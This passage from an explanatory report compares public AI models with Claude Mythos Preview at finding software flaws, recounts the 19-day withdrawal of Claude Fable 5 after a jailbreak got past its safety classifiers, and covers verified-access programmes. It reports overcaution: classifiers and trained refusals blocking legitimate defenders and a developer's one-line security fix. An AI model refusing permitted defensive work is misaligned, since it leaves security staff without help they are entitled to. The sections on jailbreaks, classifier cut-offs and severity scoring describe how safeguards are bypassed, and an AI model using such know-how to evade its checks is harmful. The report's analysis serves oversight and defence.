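| Semgrep, whole file | 2 | The file | No model explained either flaw in full in any run |
| Semgrep, one function | 2 | The function | FreeBSD: three hosted models recognised it every time. OpenBSD: no model explained it reliably |
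| Vidoc Security | 5 | The file, which the model then divided up itself | Claude Opus 4.6 found 3, GPT-5.4 found 2 |
| *Will It Mythos?* | 9 | The file | The best models found 4 |

The nine-bug benchmark shows most clearly the difference between recognising a bug and finding one. It includes only bugs that Claude Opus could identify when pointed straight at them, and several other models could do the same. When the models were told only which file to read, the best of them found four of the nine. According to a reader discussion of *Will It Mythos?*, that group included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4. Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, later matched them, though it got some extra attempts when its server crashed. One run per bug is too few to rank the models, since four out of nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 73 per cent.

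All these comparisons favor Mythos Preview, because the testers chose bugs that it had found. None of the testers measured how often it finds them in a single attempt. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD presumably included some in which Mythos Preview examined the right code and missed the flaw, so a public model that misses it eight times may not be as far behind as it looks.

The same model also did better or worse depending on how the testers organised the search. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's. Vidoc had the model divide the file into chunks and then ran a separate copy of the model on each, so the copy with the right chunk had a task close to Semgrep's easier one. GPT-5.4 missed the flaw in all three runs with the same setup. Vidoc does not report how many false alarms came from the other chunks, of which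 the FreeBSD file alone had 41.

### Counting the false alarms

Soon after Fort published the first test, a reader gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tried the corrected code on seven models. GPT-OSS-120b called it safe in all three runs, but 13 of the group's 19 runs raised a false alarm. The same models had recognised the real flaw every time, though a model that called all code vulnerable would have got the same result.

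Recall and precision measure these abilities separately. Recall is the share of the real flaws that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its reports that describe real flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and a model recognises 90 per cent of the flawed functions but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. It will report nine of the ten flaws, along with about 500 of the 9,990 sound functions. Its recall is 90 per cent, but its precision is 9/509, less than 2 per cent, so someone has to read about 57 reports for every real flaw found.

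Sellers' figures need the same care. According to The Next Web, AISLE claims a false-positive rate below 5 per cent for its commercial scanner. That is excellent if it means that fewer than 5 per cent of the scanner's reports are wrong. But if it means that the scanner wrongly flags just under 5 per cent of sound code, the scanner could raise almost as many false alarms as the model in the example.

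AISLE's second test addressed the complaint about hand-picked code by scanning every file in the FreeBSD kernel. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a scanner of about 1,700 lines. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence. The default model was GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest that OpenAI then offered. Hundreds of findings remained after these reviews, and Fort selected the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores for closer review. Some were real, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD was still assessing. The weekend's scans and benchmarks cost less than $100 in fees.

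Fort does not say how many of those 30 to 40 were false reports, and nobody knows what was in the hundreds below them. The simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had earlier discovered in the encryption library OpenSSL.

*System Over Model, Tested*, an independent rerun published by clearbluejar, used the same scanner on the roughly 50 files around the known FreeBSD flaw, with open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Google's Gemma 4 31B produced 157 candidates and passed 30 of them as valid. Its author, who teaches courses on such tools, read all 30 and found one real defect, but it was not the known flaw. The miss was bad luck, since Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file that contains it.

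Repetition did not get rid of the false alarms, but one more check removed most of them. The same model had to trace how an attacker could reach the suspect code, and it rejected any finding for which it found no route. This cut the 30 findings to five. In a separate trial, the check kept the known flaw all five times. The whole project cost about $12.

### Flaws that nobody had reported

New finds are better evidence than repeats, because a tester cannot give a model hints about a flaw that nobody knows about. Niels Provos reports both in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). He had added the faulty OpenBSD code himself in 1998, and he found the flaw again with Anthropic's public models, though he knew what was there and had to steer them. After improving his harness, he switched to GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it found an 18-year-old flaw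 in a widely used library.

An investigation with GLM-5.1 cost around $30, about as much as one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a smaller model could not run the workflow, and Provos used the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 to work out how dangerous the new flaw was.

AISLE makes a larger claim based on new flaws it found itself. In June, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counted the flaws that public advisories credit to AISLE and Anthropic. The advisories credit each company with three in FreeBSD. In OpenSSL's April release, they credit AISLE with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. The software's maintainers confirmed these flaws, so the count does not depend on AISLE's own claims.

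A later comparison had a cleaner design. In August, curl's founder wrote publicly that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. AISLE then submitted 29 reports. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) says that curl's security team quickly accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. He does not say what happened to the other 23.

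These counts show that a small company can find real flaws in heavily tested software without Mythos Preview. They are weak evidence that AISLE's system is equally good, because the counts also depend on where each company searched, for how long and with how many people. They are also so small that one find can change which company leads. AISLE points out that it would lead three to two in FreeBSD if it left out an Anthropic find published in late March. AISLE also has security specialists who fine-tune the models and design the system, so a customer who downloads the same model will not get the same results.

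However, the penetration tester's essay cites a test in which another security company, XBOW, found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code.

### How a harness makes up for a weaker model

A harness can make finding a flaw more like recognising one. It cuts the code into short passages and has a model check each one, so the model doesn't have to guess where the flaw is. It can also run the model on the same passage several times. If a model spots a flaw in 30 per cent of attempts, the chance of spotting it at least once is about 83 per cent in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵) and 97 per cent in ten. Low prices make these runs practical. Fort estimates that GPT-OSS-120b costs about 600 times less per token than Mythos Preview.

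Every extra attempt also adds false alarms, so the harness has to remove them cheaply. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has separate agents try to disprove each finding. In the 10,000-function example, a check that removed 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real flaws would leave about 25 false reports and eight real ones. Repetition and checking won't find a flaw that the model never recognises.

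Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gives the most striking figures for the effect. Semgrep tested how well models find a bug that makes a website show a record to any user who asks for it, without checking that the record is theirs. The test set has 275 labelled cases in four codebases, according to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. Semgrep scored each model by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so the score is low if either is low.

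| Model | F1 in a general-purpose harness | F1 in Semgrep's product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% (pooled with Opus 4.7) | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 39% | Not reported |

Semgrep's headline claim that GLM-5.2 beats Claude rests on one run of one task. GLM-5.2 ran in a minimal harness, while the Claude models ran in Anthropic's own coding tool. GLM-5.2's two-point lead over Opus 4.6 could easily be chance, though AISI also found the two models about level on its narrow security tasks. The other open-weight models scored between 17 and 23 per cent. The gain from Semgrep's product is much larger than any of these differences. The product first lists the places where users can request data, then sends the model to each of them. However, Semgrep built it for this kind of search and also chose the test. In the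 harness study described earlier, GPT-5.5 gained only 2 per cent, so the benefit evidently varies greatly with the task and the starting point.

Vincenzo Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compares open-weight models with Claude Opus, first inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and then with a different harness. The open models trailed Opus on the harder targets, but a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. Because it shares a base model with GLM-5, Iozzo concludes that post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model works, matters more than architecture.

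Other, less detailed tests suggest the same. *Open weight models vs frontier models*, by Hacktron, another vendor, reports that when eight models were run in one harness, the open-weight ones still trailed the frontier ones by a narrow gap. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that a small Qwen model running on a laptop produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6, but only with the right harness. Those counts may include false positives.

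The advantage of a good harness may also be temporary. PentesterLab (2026) describes a security company, Winfunc, that is removing instructions from its system because current models do much of that reasoning without them.

### Restricting a model by name or by score

A rule that names Mythos Preview doesn't restrict a public model in a good harness. If regulators base the rule on measured capability instead, they have to choose which harness to test with. On Semgrep's test, the same GPT-5.5 model scored 20 per cent in one harness and 61 per cent in another, so the choice would determine whether it looked weak or strong. A regulator could test every model in the best harness available, but someone may publish a better one the following week, and AISLE's scanner is already free to download.

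Restricting models by size would work no better. GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 share a base model, so a parameter limit would treat them alike, even though Iozzo found GLM-5.1 clearly better at this work. If governments restricted harnesses instead, they would also affect developers who use the same programs to check their own code.

Raw capability still matters for people who cannot build a harness or judge its output. If newer models need less help, as PentesterLab suggests, testing a model without a harness will better reflect what an unskilled user could do with it. A capability threshold would then be more informative than it is today, but still a poor guide to what a skilled team could do with a weaker model.

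### Building exploits

None of these tests shows a public model building the kind of attack that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Fort asked the small models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible answers, but nobody tested them. When he described the main practical obstacle, several models suggested ways around it, but none suggested the one Mythos Preview used. By June he was saying that AISLE did not claim to match Mythos at writing exploits. Vidoc did not attempt the full FreeBSD attack either.

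Cloudflare had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and compared it with other leading models in the same harness. The other models found a fair number of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned about them better than the company expected. However, they did not combine the bugs into an attack, while Mythos Preview could join several minor bugs into one serious exploit.

The penetration tester's essay cites a similar gap on ExploitBench, a set of 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, a complete takeover, on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Public models could therefore do much of the work of finding bugs in spring 2026, at least with a good harness and someone to check the results. But the best public evidence still showed Mythos Preview clearly ahead at exploiting them.

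Fort answers that defenders rarely need exploits, because attackers can't use a flaw once it is repaired. This is a good argument that defenders can do without Mythos Preview, but Anthropic restricted the model because of what attackers might do with it. Defenders also have some use for exploits, since a working attack is the best proof that a flaw is dangerous enough to fix first.

A better harness might narrow the gap in exploits too, as Fort expects. Making many cheap attempts suits exploits in one respect, because an attack either works or fails and the harness can discard the failures automatically. But this helps only if the model has some chance of success on each attempt, and the tests of small and open-weight models did not measure that chance.

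## The 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried the next stage of its plan, a public release with safeguards. On 9 June 2026 it launched two versions of one new model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, with safety classifiers meant to block its use for attacking software. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models, and by that night nobody could use either. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

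### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of protection. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, uses classifiers to monitor each conversation as it happens, and afterwards searches records of past use for patterns of misuse. When a classifier detects a dangerous request or answer, it blocks Fable 5's response, and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

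Anthropic sorts security requests by risk. A request for a chain of exploits is clearly harmful, while a request to search a program for vulnerabilities is ambiguous, because attackers and defenders both make it. The classifiers block both kinds, along with requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin. A classifier typically scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests that look innocent but also blocks more honest users. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

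In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic says that at least 95 per cent of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5's own answers. This means a safeguard passed some of the work to Opus in up to one session in 20. If 5 per cent of sessions were interrupted in this way and one session in a thousand was malicious, at least 49 of every 50 interrupted sessions would have belonged to honest users. The 95 per cent figure is an average over all customers, and people who work on security would have run into the safeguards far more often.

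The margin also limits the damage when a jailbreak succeeds. A minor jailbreak gets a request past classifiers that should have blocked it, but the request falls within the margin, so the answer is of little use to an attacker. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, so an attacker needs another jailbreak for a different task. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour with one technique. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, a universal jailbreak for security tasks would give any member of the public roughly what Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

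Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but that someone would probably find one eventually. The company had reason to expect this, because about a year earlier it had invited the public to break another of its defences and they had succeeded. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the participants broke it within five days, after about 3,700 hours of combined work, and that they found a universal jailbreak. With Fable 5, the company aimed to make broader jailbreaks harder to develop than narrow ones, and to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect and stop any that were still found.

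### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was a launch partner in Glasswing. Within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of this jailbreak almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but added that he was worried about the security skills of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

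At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

Officials describe a longer and more patient exchange. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote in a post that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest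 AI models*). *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not promise to pull the model. Officials who thought they had proof of a danger could easily take that as a refusal, even if Amodei did not mean it as one.

A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models.

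### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export law broadly defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

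Blocking users abroad would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would also have had to identify foreigners inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston or the foreign engineers on its own staff. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect at once, so the only sure way to comply was to cut off all users. Only a small number of approved organisations used Mythos 5, but they employ foreigners too.

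The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence, without the usual public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product.

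Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations allow the Commerce Department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual basis for concern about that risk, given the models' reported capabilities. But the concern is about certain countries, and the order applied equally to nationals of others, such as Canada and Germany.

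It is harder to say whether someone who uses a hosted model receives an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal authority plausible and distinguishes three things the government might control. Controlling only the weights would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers, but Anthropic's foreign researchers would lose access. The government might control dangerous answers if they count as information needed to build or use something already on the control lists. Controlling all use of the model, as the order did, is the hardest to justify. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests they did not already cover it.

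Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects the possible government reply that access to a model gives away its technology because rivals can copy its skills by distillation. It draws an analogy to the version of a program that runs on a customer's machine, which the deemed-export rule expressly excludes even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should bring access to a model under the rule when users see only its answers.

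On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether models from other developers, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted, also had the capability. They also asked what evidence would be enough to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

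### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a much lighter approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' security skills. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

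The order also directs agencies to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. They are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the covered models where appropriate. Glasswing had reached these kinds of organisation least. Under one clause, nothing in the section on releases authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

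Lutnick used a different law, so he did not break that clause, but his action made a licence compulsory for two models. Sources told FOX Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the executive order. However, the company launched the model a week after the President signed the order, when the agencies still had until about 1 August to design the voluntary procedure. Anthropic had gone through a less formal process. A person close to the company says in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Axios' source says only that the government was warned of the launch several times and did not object.

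### The government's case

Officials have not published their evidence, so their case is known only from interviews and posts. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. FOX Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Another official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

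The concern was reasonable on its face. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with added safeguards. When someone gets past those safeguards on one task, an official cannot know within a day whether the same method works on many others. A mistaken shutdown is also reversible, unlike an attack on a bank or a power grid. The assurance that the jailbreak was narrow came from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. One source complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said that the order would never have happened if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem.

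The jailbreak explains only part of the order. It bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. Concern about Chinese access fits that part of the order better. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* tied the controls to a report that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* account in which the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. According to the *Post*, the NSA was pressing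 for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Politics may also have influenced the June order. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use the models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defence Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the label had been right. This makes the official reasons harder to accept without question, but it does not show that the government invented the risk.

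### What weaker models could find

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic reports that it tried the same tasks on other models, and that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

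The company had a financial interest in this result. It had filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and its newest product was off the market. For months it had stressed how far Mythos was ahead of other models, and The Decoder noted the irony that the company now had to argue the opposite. Both claims can be true if Mythos's lead is mainly in building exploits and combining flaws, as the comparisons with public models suggest, because Amazon's report contained little of either.

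Anthropic has partial outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask. But *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, in The Decoder, notes that she read it at Anthropic's request, and her opinion of the report does not replicate the test. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company, including people from Nvidia, a Glasswing partner. No outside laboratory appears to have published a replication.

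Anthropic also does not say how many attempts each model had in the test, or whether the models searched all the code or only the part with the flaw. The amount of code searched decided most of the results in the attempts to repeat Mythos Preview's finds. The claim is still plausible, because Anthropic describes the flaws as minor, relatively simple and already known, and small models had recognised harder ones when testers showed them the right function.

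The test also covers only Amazon's report. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, while FOX Business attributes the workaround to six companies. The other five have not published their findings, and if any of them found something worse, Anthropic's comparison would not cover it.

### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick dealt with the problem of nationality by exempting the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at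 any time, and that the controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Frenkel and Swanson of the *New York Times*, who saw the letter, report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. When Anthropic announced the agreement, Glasswing partners outside the approved list, including those abroad, were still waiting for access to Mythos 5.

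Anthropic set out its own commitments in more detail:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government evaluators get early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- When the company finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it informs the government quickly and shares the new safeguards for independent testing.
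- It provides dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and its competitors on a common, voluntary standard for testing.

Most of this resembles the voluntary framework in the executive order, but Anthropic agreed to it while its products were under a licence requirement. When Lutnick first imposed that requirement, one person told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI received no public order, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

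The technical change was smaller. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. The failure of the old safeguards had prompted the Commerce Department's order, but Anthropic says that the department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

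The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how much more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the relaunch, some users complained that the model had become more restrictive about coding and refused basic questions in biology. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

The benefit of the new classifier is doubtful. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request, a user may get the same help from a different Anthropic model. That is tolerable if the help was never dangerous, but then the new block adds little safety and still causes false alarms. Its main use may have been to give both sides a way to end the dispute.

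### Scoring a jailbreak

Officials and the company had argued for days about whether the jailbreak was serious, without any agreed way of measuring that. Anthropic therefore proposed a severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* lists five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The level depends on four criteria:

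| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | It gives even experts much more than existing tools do |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two, with little skill |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique online |

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the others, since the company told officials the method was relatively simple. The overall level would depend on how the scale ranks a small, easy gain relative to a large, difficult one.

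The capability gain from a jailbreak also depends on when it is measured. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have helped an attacker a great deal, but the same answer today would count as no gain because ordinary scanners already find it. This makes sense for judging a single jailbreak, since blocking what everyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But it also means that each new open-weight model lowers the score of every jailbreak that unlocks something the open model can do. A developer could then relax its safeguards simply because others had released stronger models. If every developer measures itself against the rest, the accepted level of risk can keep rising even though no developer ever scores badly.

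Anthropic has promised to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems. It is still unclear who decides a jailbreak's score. In June, Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from the same report, and a shared scale will help only if someone other than the developer also runs the comparison with weaker models.

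### What the shutdown took away

The withdrawal itself worked. On 12 June, less than five hours after the letter arrived, Anthropic switched off a model that it says it had offered to hundreds of millions of people. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker could still have used other models to find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8 stayed online on Anthropic's own website and GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's, and anyone with the hardware could run Kimi K2.7. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, came out in China during the suspension.

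The order could have done more about abilities that other models lacked, above all the skill at building exploits that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. But the gain here was also limited, because Fable 5's classifiers already blocked the public's requests for exploits and only approved organisations had Mythos 5. The order protected the government against the risk that someone would find a much broader jailbreak during those 19 days, and the risk that Mythos 5 would leak through a partner. Nobody has published an estimate of either risk. No universal jailbreak was known by 30 June, but this is weak evidence that the first risk was small, because testers outside the company and the government had no access to the model for most of that time.

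The loss to defenders was more definite. Glasswing partners could not use Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and partners abroad went without it for longer. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's newest models. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Toner, who supports limited measures to buy time, calls export control very poorly suited to the purpose because it shut out allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for defence. A rule based on nationality treats a security team in Seoul or Brussels the same as a foreign intelligence service, and does nothing to stop an American criminal.

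## Verified access, and the defenders it shut out

Verified access relaxes the safeguards only for people who can prove their identity and occupation, whereas the Commerce Department's June order sorted users by nationality. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak Trusted Access. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. Both companies expanded their programmes during the year, but in July the filters on hosted models still stopped Hugging Face's engineers from analysing an attack on their own systems.

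### Why a filter cannot read intent

A safety classifier sees only the text of the request, any attached files, and the model's answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer repairing the code and an attacker studying a widely used product might both ask this, and the right answer to both is the same list of flaws. Asking users to explain their purpose doesn't help much, because an attacker can lie, as the hacker in Uren's essay did when he told the models that his work was authorised.

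Defensive requests can look more suspicious than an attacker's. Someone investigating a break-in has to submit the intruder's commands and malicious programs, and someone testing a fix may want a working attack to check that the attack now fails. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 real-world examples to study how models refuse authorised defensive tasks whose wording resembles an attack. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They argue that safety training has concentrated on preventing misuse and has obscured the failure to help defenders.

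As with Fable 5's safeguards, even a very accurate filter would mostly block honest people, because attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. The filter catches 99 of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999. About 99 per cent of the 10,098 requests it blocks are therefore harmless. For even half of its blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 10,000.

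The filter may still be worth having, even if it interrupts 1 per cent of honest requests, if each of the 99 malicious requests would have led to a serious attack. But the interruptions fall mostly on the defenders whom the restriction is supposed to help. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, calls the effect a "safety penalty": after each refusal, an analyst has to do the work by hand, which takes time that analysts don't have during an attack.

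Ordinary developers run into the filters too. The software engineer behind techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a simple oversight with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. Anthropic says nobody needs special access for everyday secure development, so by its own standard the block was probably a mistake. He knew he could apply for an exemption, but he objected that protecting his own service would then mean waiting several days, handing over his passport and letting Anthropic keep his data.

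### What the programmes unlock

A developer can turn off a safety classifier for a single account, but trained refusals are part of the model, so OpenAI also trains versions that refuse less. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, at first offered ordinary models with the outer filters removed, while the upper tier, Daybreak Red, offers the versions trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of requests for advanced, risky work, such as developing exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary model, completed 1.5 per cent of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent through the Blue tier. The special version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue is therefore of little use to professional exploit writers, but it may be enough for people who analyse malware. The test measures how often a model responds, not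 how well it does the work. In another OpenAI test, on finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

By the start of December 2026, the two programmes had five tiers between them:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol, for work such as malware analysis and incident response |
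| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models too, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking that reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on computer systems to test them, including exploit development |
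| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks to test critical systems such as power grids |

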